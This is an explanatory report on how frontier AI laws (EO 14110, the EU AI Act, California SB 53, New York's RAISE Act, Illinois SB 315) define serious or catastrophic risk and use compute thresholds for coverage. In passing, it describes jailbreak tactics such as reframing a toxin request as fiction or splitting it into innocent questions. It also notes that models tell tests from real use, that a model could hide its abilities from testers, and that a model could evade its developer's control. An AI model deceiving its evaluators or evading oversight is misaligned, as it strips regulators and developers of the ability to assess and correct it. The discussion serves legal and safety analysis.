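# Defining "serious risk" to security in AI regulation, and the compute thresholds that decide which models are covered

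## Two questions every frontier AI law must answer

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governments adopt them because they worry that such a model could contribute to grave harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Depending on the law, a company may have to publish a safety plan, test its models for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents to a government office. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, three US states and the European Union have statutes of this kind. Two US presidents have also issued executive orders on the subject.

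Legislators are regulating frontier AI to prevent disasters that have not yet happened. In the findings that open California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), they expressed "concern" that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but cited no disaster that an AI model had already caused. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

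No one can tell from the plans for a model whether it will have dangerous abilities. Developers choose the data, the model's size and the length of the training run, then test the trained model to find out what it can do. These tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

A frontier AI law therefore needs a definition of the harm and a rule for coverage. The definition specifies which outcomes are grave enough to regulate, using a number of deaths, a sum of money or a looser standard such as a "serious" risk to security. The coverage rule specifies which models or companies must comply. If the law instead applied to any model able to cause the defined harm, a company would have to determine whether its model could cause that harm before it knew whether the law applied. That is a very hard scientific question, and a company that preferred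 not to comply would have an incentive to conclude that its model could not.

California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year and to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on dangerous ability does badly on all three criteria. Most of the laws instead use a proxy that is easy to measure, the amount of computation that went into the model. Any proxy will misclassify some models, and the Center for Data Innovation notes that a definition can be broad enough to burden fairly harmless models or narrow enough to miss risky ones.

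### The laws and orders, by date

- Executive Order 14110 (US federal): President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- EU AI Act, formally *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*: its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission (2025).
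- SB 53 (California): Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- RAISE Act (New York): Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026; it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
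- Executive Order 14409 (US federal): President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026.
- SB 315 (Illinois): Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, with effect from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Foundation models and how developers train them

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Under SB 53 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an AI model counts as a foundation model if its developer trained it on broad data and meant it to produce general output, and if people can adapt it to many different tasks. The EU's "general-purpose AI model" is a closely related category. Both categories include a language model that translates, writes software and answers questions about chemistry, but not a program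 that only plays chess.

This generality causes much of the legal difficulty, because the same ability can be used for good or harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and could also help terrorists develop new toxins. A legislature that banned the ability would lose the medicines too.

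A model is also distinct from the product people use, and the coverage rules apply to the model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

Training gives a model its abilities. A model contains a great many numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Each time the model makes an error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by training it further on material from one field (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones (reinforcement learning). Bengio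 and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

During training, an algorithm finds patterns in the data and encodes them in the model's weights. Engineers don't write the model's abilities by hand, so a company can know the exact budget of a training run and still be unsure what the finished model will be able to do.

The word "frontier" came into policy use in 2023 for models at the leading edge. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, points out that it describes a model's position relative to others rather than a technology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model by comparison with other widely deployed models, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. The California, New York and Illinois laws instead use a numerical threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model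 whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

### Operations as a unit

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Computers store many numbers in floating-point form, as a whole number and an exponent that places the point, much as 0.00314 can be written as 314 × 10^-5. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) and the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) both define the unit as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". The state laws also count operations on whole numbers.

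Training compute is the total number of such operations that a developer uses to train a model. A chip that performed 10^15 FLOP per second without pause would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. With 100,000 of those chips, the same total would take less than twelve days. Training compute is like the distance on a car's odometer, while FLOP per second is like the speed on its speedometer.

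Specialists also confuse total operations with operations per second. An appendix to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the unit for compute thresholds as "floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)" but lists figures such as 10^26, which are totals. If a law used that wording and were read literally, its threshold would apply to a computer's speed, regardless of how long the computer ran.

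### Red-teaming

Once a model exists, its developer can try to make it misbehave through red-teaming, which Executive Order 14110 defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Dedicated teams usually do this work, using an adversary's methods. A tester might ask a model for instructions for making a toxin and, if it refuses, present the same request as a scene in a novel or split it into a dozen innocent-looking questions. According to Rijo, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming with partners including the US and UK government testing institutes.

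Developers also run capability evaluations, which score a model on set tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a piece of software. Red-teaming is a more open-ended search for dangerous outputs. If a tester extracts a toxin recipe, that proves the model can supply it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, since a more skilled team might succeed.

### Harm, capability and scoping thresholds

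People debating these laws use "threshold" to mean at least three different things. As an example, suppose a company trains a model called Marlin with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Marlin writes text and software, and it is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software.

The company first encounters the law at the scoping threshold, the measurable line that decides whether a rule covers a model or developer. In the three state laws, the line for models is 10^26 operations, and Marlin took twice that. Before training began, the company could work out that Marlin would cross the line, because its own plan fixed the total. Crossing it shows only that Marlin took a lot of computing.

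The company needs a capability threshold, the level of tested ability at which it will treat Marlin as dangerous. Suppose its safety plan sets the threshold at being able to break into a well-defended corporate network with no human help. Testers build such a network, and Marlin fails to get in. After three more months of post-training it succeeds, so the plan requires the company to add safeguards before release. SB 53 leaves it to large developers to define these thresholds. Several had done so before any law required it. OpenAI's framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities.

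The harm threshold is the level of injury or damage at which a law treats a possible outcome as grave enough to regulate. In California and Illinois, it is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose Marlin, after its release, breaks into a hospital chain's computers and does $40 million of damage, with nobody hurt. Marlin passed the other two thresholds long ago, but the damage is only one twenty-fifth of the legal figure. The threshold also matters before any harm occurs, because the company has to assess whether Marlin could contribute to an incident of that size.

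If the company had achieved the same hacking ability with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, Marlin would be just as dangerous, but none of the state laws would cover it, though it would still exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. If the company had used its 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model that could only translate text, the state laws would still cover that model. California's legislators recognized the first problem. They conceded in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

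Koessler and colleagues argue that training compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, but good enough for an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They think tested capabilities should trigger the extra safety measures. They also found that terms were used inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, used "risk thresholds" for what were levels of capability.

A government can also merge the capability and scoping thresholds, so that a model's capabilities determine whether it is covered. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for classified tests of cyber ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Outsiders cannot say where the threshold lies because the administration had still not released the framework by mid-October 2026, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many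 Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

### Likelihood and severity

In risk management, and in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A harm threshold addresses only severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-1,000 chance per year of $2 billion in damage gives an expected loss of $2 million a year, and so does a one-in-ten chance per year of $20 million in damage, but a law with a harm threshold of $1 billion covers only the first. Legislators who set a high harm threshold have chosen to focus on rare disasters and leave frequent, smaller losses to other laws.

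Regulators in older industries often put numbers on both the probability and the severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An equivalent rule for AI might limit how much a model may increase the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

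No legislature has written such a rule for frontier models, mostly for practical reasons. Choosing a number of deaths is easy, but to estimate how likely Marlin is to cause them, the company would need to know how many criminals will try to use it, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. It also has no long record of comparable accidents to draw on. Koessler and colleagues consider present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and add that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates.

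SB 53 specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no number for its likelihood, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". This avoids false precision, but two companies that each put the chance of a billion-dollar attack at one in 10,000 could reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is material, and neither would be clearly wrong. A limit agreed in advance would make it harder for a company to look at its own estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider this one of the main arguments for such a limit. As a compromise, they propose that companies use rough risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, but not as the only basis. Executive Order 14110, the earliest of the six instruments, gave no number for either severity or likelihood and relied on the word "serious".

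## "Serious risk to security": the definition in the 2023 US executive order

Executive Order 14110 covered dangerous models, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI, among other subjects. Its main duties for developers applied to one category, the "dual-use foundation model". In export control, "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military uses. A company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to report to the federal government.

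A model must meet all five parts of the definition in section 3(k) of the Federal Register text. It must have been trained on broad data, "generally" use self-supervision, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also show "high levels of performance", or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a "serious risk" to security, "national economic security" or "national public health or safety".

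### The technical clauses

The "broad data" requirement excludes a model trained for one job on one kind of material, such as a model that reads chest X-rays. The order doesn't say how broad the data must be. A model trained on much of the public internet meets the requirement under any interpretation, but one trained on every chemistry journal and nothing else might not.

Self-supervision means training a model on raw data, without examples labeled by hand. The algorithm hides the next word of a sentence, the model predicts it, and the prediction is compared with the hidden word. This lets developers train on trillions of words. The clause describes how language models learn without naming them, but "generally" makes it a weak condition. Using another method for part of the training would not have exempted a model, and it is unclear whether even a model trained entirely by other methods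 would have been exempt.

Parameters are the model's weights. A developer can count them exactly, so this is the most objective of the five clauses, although "tens of billions" could mean a minimum of ten billion or of twenty. The minimum excluded small models, so a model with eight billion parameters and the same abilities as a larger one would have been outside the definition, however dangerous it was.

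Wide applicability overlaps with broad data, but it concerns the model's uses rather than its training. These four clauses describe a large foundation model, whether harmless or dangerous, and only the last clause distinguishes between the two.

### The clause about danger

The order gives three examples of how a task might pose a serious risk. The words "such as by" introduce them, so officials could have added others.

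The weapons example is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It depends on how much easier the model makes this for someone without training, compared with what that person could already do. A model that only repeats what any virologist knows may still qualify, if a novice could not otherwise have found or understood it. The order gives no number for "substantially" either, so it is unclear whether raising a novice's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would count, since the chance would be ten times higher but the attempt would still be almost certain to fail.

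The cyber example is a model that enables "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets. Here the order doesn't mention non-experts, so a model could count even if only a skilled intelligence service could use it. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them doesn't match the example, and neither does one that can exploit only a single obscure program.

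The third example is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Unlike the other two, it doesn't require a weapon, target or attacker. The evader could be the model itself or a person who uses the model to hide something from a supervisor. The example also has no qualifier like "substantially" or "powerful". A model that concealed from its testers how well it could write software might satisfy the wording, even if nobody was harmed.

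The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" extends the definition to models that lack a dangerous ability on the day of release. Without it, a company could have released a model that needed only an easy change to become dangerous, and would have had no obligations to the government when someone else made that change. But the definition doesn't specify what counts as "easily". Most real cases lie between an afternoon's work on a rented computer, which is presumably easy, and a year's work by a specialist team with a rare data set, which presumably isn't. How easy a change is also depends on who has access to the model's weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are free to download, but if the company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can make only the changes it allows.

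Under the last sentence of the definition, a model still qualified if the company supplied it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting its unsafe capabilities. Officials were therefore to judge a model by its capabilities, regardless of what the company let customers do with it. There is a good reason for this rule, because a persistent tester can sometimes get a model to answer a request it first refused, and a thief who copies the weights can leave the product's filters behind. The drawback is that a company with excellent safeguards stayed in the same category as a company with none. The first company could only describe its safeguards in its report.

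### What the word "serious" leaves open

The order does not quantify "serious", so the word could apply to a remote chance of a national catastrophe or to a much smaller harm that is nearly certain. If a model helped fraudsters steal $500 million a year in small sums, many people would suffer, but lawyers could argue either way about whether the thefts threatened national economic security. The word "national" at least suggests a scale for economic and health risks, while "security", the first item in the list, has no such qualifier.

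The order also defines the risk by the tasks a model can perform, whereas the later state laws define it by an outcome, such as a number of deaths from one incident. The order's definition is more practical because testers can measure in a laboratory how well a model performs a task, without forecasting how people will misuse it.

How much risk a task poses, however, depends on who does it. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software is useful when the hospital's staff do it but dangerous when an extortionist does. The definition doesn't account for a task's benefits. It also doesn't say whether a high level of performance is high compared with an average adult, an expert or existing software. If several free models can already do the same thing, a new model that matches them adds little danger, yet it would seem to meet the definition just as they do.

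This vagueness would be a serious flaw in a ban, because a company could break the law without knowing it. It matters less in a duty to report, because a company that reported unnecessarily would have lost some staff time, and officials could have used the reports to work out which abilities deserved concern. But a company still has to know whether the duty applies to it, and the definition gives little help, as some hypothetical models show.

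### Three hard cases

Suppose a company trains a large general model that is very good at planning how to make chemical compounds. Medicinal chemists use it to find cheaper routes to new drugs, but a poisoner could use it to make a toxic substance. The model easily meets the technical clauses. Whether it meets the danger clause depends on how the task is described. "Planning a synthesis" is ordinary industrial work, while "planning the synthesis of a nerve agent" is close to the order's own example, and the model may use the same skill for both. Its usefulness to drug makers doesn't count in its favor, because benefits aren't part of the definition.

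The risk also depends on what the poisoner intends, since killing one relative would hardly threaten a nation's security, but contaminating a city's water would threaten public health on a national scale. The order sets no numerical threshold to separate the two cases. The better reading is that the chemistry model qualifies if it would give a novice substantial help toward a weapon capable of mass harm. This reading relies on the order's example about weapons, because the word "serious" is too vague to decide the case.

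The easiest of the three cases is a model that could explain how to carry out a dangerous procedure but refuses to. Under the safeguards sentence, officials must disregard the refusals, so the model already has the ability as the definition uses the term. The phrase about easy modification leads to the same result, because a few hours of fine-tuning on examples of compliant answers would remove the refusals.

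A harder case is a model whose developer removed the dangerous material from the training data. The definition's sentence about safeguards doesn't apply, because the model has no hidden ability for a safeguard to block. Whether the model meets the definition then depends on how easily someone could teach it the missing material. It qualifies if brief fine-tuning on published papers would be enough, but probably doesn't if the work would take scarce data and expert help. The company would have to try the modification, or pay someone else to try it, to find out.

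The last case is a model with seven billion parameters, trained only on genetic sequences, that can propose changes to a virus. It has fewer than the required tens of billions of parameters, its training data are arguably too narrow to be "broad", and it can be used only within biology. It therefore falls outside the definition on at least one ground and probably on three, even if its suggestions would be valuable to someone designing a pathogen. A small specialized tool may also need an expert to operate it, in which case it does little for the non-experts in the weapons example. The order covers such models in a separate rule with its own compute threshold.

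### The interim technical conditions

The reporting duty extended to companies that planned to build a "potential" dual-use foundation model, so it needed a criterion that companies could apply to a planned model. Section 4.2(b) of the order required the secretary of commerce to define "technical conditions" for reporting, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report if they met the numerical thresholds in the order.

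One condition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Another set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letter codes of DNA or proteins, regardless of their number of parameters. The seven-billion-parameter virus model therefore exceeded the reporting threshold if it was trained with 2 × 10^23 operations, even though it fell outside the definition.

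The condition applied to "any model" above the compute threshold, but companies had to supply information only about "dual-use foundation models". The virus model's developer could have argued that its model crossed the threshold but didn't meet that definition, so it had nothing to report. The more natural reading is that the thresholds temporarily replaced the definition, since the biology condition would otherwise have had little effect.

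The remaining condition applied to computing clusters, which are large groups of linked machines, whether or not anyone had trained a model on them. A cluster's owner had to report it if the machines were in a single data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum, but at 40 percent of it a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would therefore have learned who had the machines to train a model above that threshold in a matter of weeks, even if they had not announced any plan to do so. At full speed, the same cluster would pass the much lower biology threshold of 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes.

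The order used the same method for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". That phrase is as hard to apply as "serious risk to security". The order again supplied a temporary substitute, training with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size just described.

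Companies could use the compute thresholds to work out whether they had to report, but the thresholds did not clarify what "serious" meant. A very dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations could meet the definition without its developer having to report it. In practice, the definition stated the rule's purpose and the thresholds determined which companies it covered.

### The Defense Production Act

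A president can impose duties on private companies only with authority from the Constitution or a statute, and Congress had passed no law on advanced AI. President Biden therefore relied on *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950), a law from the Korean War. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) pointed out that this national security law would oblige companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google to disclose their safety tests.

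Presidents have mostly used the Act to get goods produced, since it lets them put government contracts ahead of a company's other orders and finance new production. During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump used it to direct General Motors and other companies to make ventilators. Biden's reporting rule used a less familiar power in section 705, which lets the president obtain information and reports from any person, as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, and to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both.

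The power extends only as far as the Act's purposes, so the order had to connect AI to "national defense". The Act defines that term broadly, to include military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact on national security", including economic security and public health or safety. The order's opening section condemns fraud, bias and disinformation, but none of these appears in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The legal basis is a likely reason, since a reporting duty for models that discriminate in hiring would have been much harder to justify as a defense measure.

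The wording probably comes from the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, which Congress enacted in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. That law defines critical infrastructure by the effects its loss would have on "security, national economic security, national public health or safety, or any combination", and the 2023 definition uses the same words in the same order. The executive order's drafters knew the text, since they cite it elsewhere in the order to define critical infrastructure. Copying would also explain why "security" appears without "national", unlike the other items.

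The drafters made one important change to the 2001 law's wording, replacing "debilitating impact on" these interests with "serious risk to" them. A debilitating impact is a severe effect that actually occurs, while a serious risk may never lead to harm. The drafters did not define the new phrase, although it sets the level of severity.

Critics doubted that the Act could support the order. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis, and that AI is not in short supply. On this view, the order collected information for future AI regulation and had too little to do with defense production. Mehra adds that courts might ask whether Congress meant to grant a power of such economic and political importance. But Mehra concedes that section 705 is a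 plausible basis for the disclosure rules, and that its broad language would give a president considerable discretion.

The objection is weaker against the definition than against the order as a whole. Mehra quotes passages on labeling AI content, bias and displaced workers to show that the order pursued vague social aims, but these passages come from the opening statements of purpose and policy. The reporting section refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the definition is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The point about the Act's purpose is harder to answer, because a company's test results on biological weapons are little help in judging whether American industry can equip the armed forces.

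### The proposed rule of 2024 and the end of the order

The Commerce Department tried to address that difficulty when it drafted a permanent reporting rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department argued that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them. The government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used the models to develop weapons.

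The executive order had defined dual-use foundation models by the danger they posed. The department now also justified collecting information about them on the grounds that the armed forces' suppliers would want to use them. The two ideas are compatible, since a model that can attack networks may also help defend them. But the department had good legal reasons to emphasize supply, because the Defense Production Act is mainly about supply.

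The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, published the proposal on September 11, 2024. It had already sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, so some reporting under the order had begun. The new rule would have required a company to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions.

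| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster connections | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
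| Cluster location | A single data center | No condition on location |

The proposal repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model almost word for word (AGORA's copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), but the duty to notify did not depend on that definition. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a weather model would have had to notify the bureau, which would then have asked about dual-use foundation models even if the company had none. The department also left "serious" undefined.

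BIS also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the rule's thresholds for models or clusters, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The public had until October 11, 2024 to comment. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the executive order on January 20, 2025. The rescission removed the presidential instruction behind the proposal, along with the definition and the interim conditions. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the Biden administration had also used a compute threshold as a proxy for capability when it restricted exports of model weights.

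The statutory power to demand information did not depend on the order. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (August 2026) reported that most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and that a House bill would extend them to 2031. As section 705 is worded, the power to demand information lasts for two years after the Act ends. A later president could therefore try to revive the reporting duty without a new law, but would again have to show that it served the national defense.

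## "Catastrophic risk": definitions that count deaths and dollars

California's legislators used two numerical thresholds instead of the federal order's undefined term "serious." Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident of a kind listed in the law. New York and Illinois later adopted almost identical wording. California settled on this definition after two bills and several drafts, and each discarded version covered a different set of disasters.

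### SB 53's definition, element by element

To count as catastrophic, a risk must satisfy every element of the definition in section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The statute requires both the stated level of harm and a listed kind of incident, although *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, presents them as alternatives. A model would therefore pose no catastrophic risk if it escaped its developer's control but could do only $10,000 of damage, or if it could cause a billion-dollar loss only in a way that isn't on the list.

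The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law defines neither word. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes those too slight or remote to matter. Another Illinois General Assembly bill used "foreseeable and non-trivial", which sounds easier to meet. A company might admit that a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster is non-trivial and still argue that it is immaterial.

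The company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This can happen even if the company never released the model. For example, thieves could copy the weights from a badly protected server, or the model could do damage while the company's own staff were using it. The model does not have to be the main cause, so its help to a terrorist may be material even though the terrorist still has to find supplies and a place to work.

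The casualty figure combines deaths and serious injuries, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. The law doesn't define "serious injury", and it doesn't require the victims to be in California. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which suggests that destroyed data count as well as destroyed buildings. A fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count. It is less clear whether lost sales do. If a cyberattack stops a carmaker's factories for a month, the company may lose $3 billion in revenue while its property is almost undamaged.

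All the harm must arise from "a single incident", another term that the law leaves undefined. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
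- evading the control of its developer or user.

Expert-level help from a model brings a weapons attack within SB 53's definition even if a person is fully in charge of the attack. SB 53 focuses on the quality of the help, whereas Executive Order 14110 focused on how much a model lowered the barrier for non-experts. A model that guided a novice through making a crude device might lower the barrier without giving expert-level help.

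Cyberattacks are different, because they don't qualify if a human supervises the model. A criminal who approves each step of an intrusion is supervising the model, so the attack doesn't qualify, however much damage it does. If the criminal only names a target and leaves the model to work overnight, the attack probably qualifies. Lawyers will dispute the cases in between. The list of crimes is also short. It omits arson, for example, so a fire that a model started on a user's instructions would qualify only if it also amounted to a listed crime, such as murder.

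Evading control doesn't have to involve a crime. It does have to be part of an incident that crosses one of the harm figures.

The law excludes some risks, including those from information that anyone could already find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion covers a model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, but probably not one that combines 200 scattered papers into a working protocol, because no reader could find the protocol in that form. The other source must not be a foundation model, so a company can't use the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

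The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as an authorized military operation. It also excludes harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This second exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

SB 53's chapter on whistleblower protections repeats the definition, except that the risk may come from any foundation model that a frontier developer handles, including one below the compute threshold. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a danger from a small model that the company has no duty to assess.

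### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both California bills. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early draft of the first, SB 1047, which concerned models with a "hazardous capability". This meant that a model could be used to cause grave harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to a model of this class. Testers would have had to compare the model with what attackers could already do. SB 53 requires this comparison only for public information.

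The version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) that the legislature passed in August 2024 used the term "critical harm". The term covered weapons that caused "mass casualties", cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. The last two had to cause either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The term also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill set no number for "mass casualties". Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

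The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed the state legislature in June 2025. It kept the term "critical harm" but replaced "mass casualties" with the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It also doubled the dollar figure to $1 billion and dropped the catch-all. Unlike SB 53, it set a demanding test for harm inflicted by another person. The developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, the other person's conduct had to be foreseeable and a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be one that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced. Few developers would expect a terrorist attack to be the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, so this test could have excluded many cases of deliberate misuse.

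In July 2025, Wiener's new bill used the phrase "catastrophic risk" and set the threshold at more than 100 people. The harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month. The draft also included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human supervision.

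By September, the definition no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct" or assistance with cyberattacks. According to a second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's supporters had narrowed its definitions and added the exclusions to address opponents' concerns. But the casualty figure fell from 100 to 50, which made the definition broader.

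New York then adopted California's definition. Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto the bill. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that preserved some of New York's provisions, but not its definition of harm. The March 2026 amendments, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the article that contained "critical harm" and put California's definition and exclusions in its place.

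Two Illinois bills, the one with the "non-trivial" wording and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, set the casualty threshold at about 100. SB 315, the Illinois bill that became law, uses California's threshold of 50 and the same list of incidents and exclusions as California.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Original RAISE Act (2025) | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
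|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Combining several events | Allowed for a series of cyberattacks | No rule | Allowed within a scheme or course of conduct | Single incident only |
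| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as crimes without meaningful human intervention | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Most serious crimes, with limited human oversight | Most serious crimes, without meaningful human intervention | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without meaningful human oversight |
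| Evading control | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |

SB 53's lower casualty figure means it would cover an attack with 70 victims, which the 2025 drafts would have left out. Its higher dollar figure excludes a $700 million attack on a power grid that SB 1047 would have covered. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not adjust its dollar figure for inflation, so smaller disasters will gradually qualify as prices rise. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years about what $740 million buys now.

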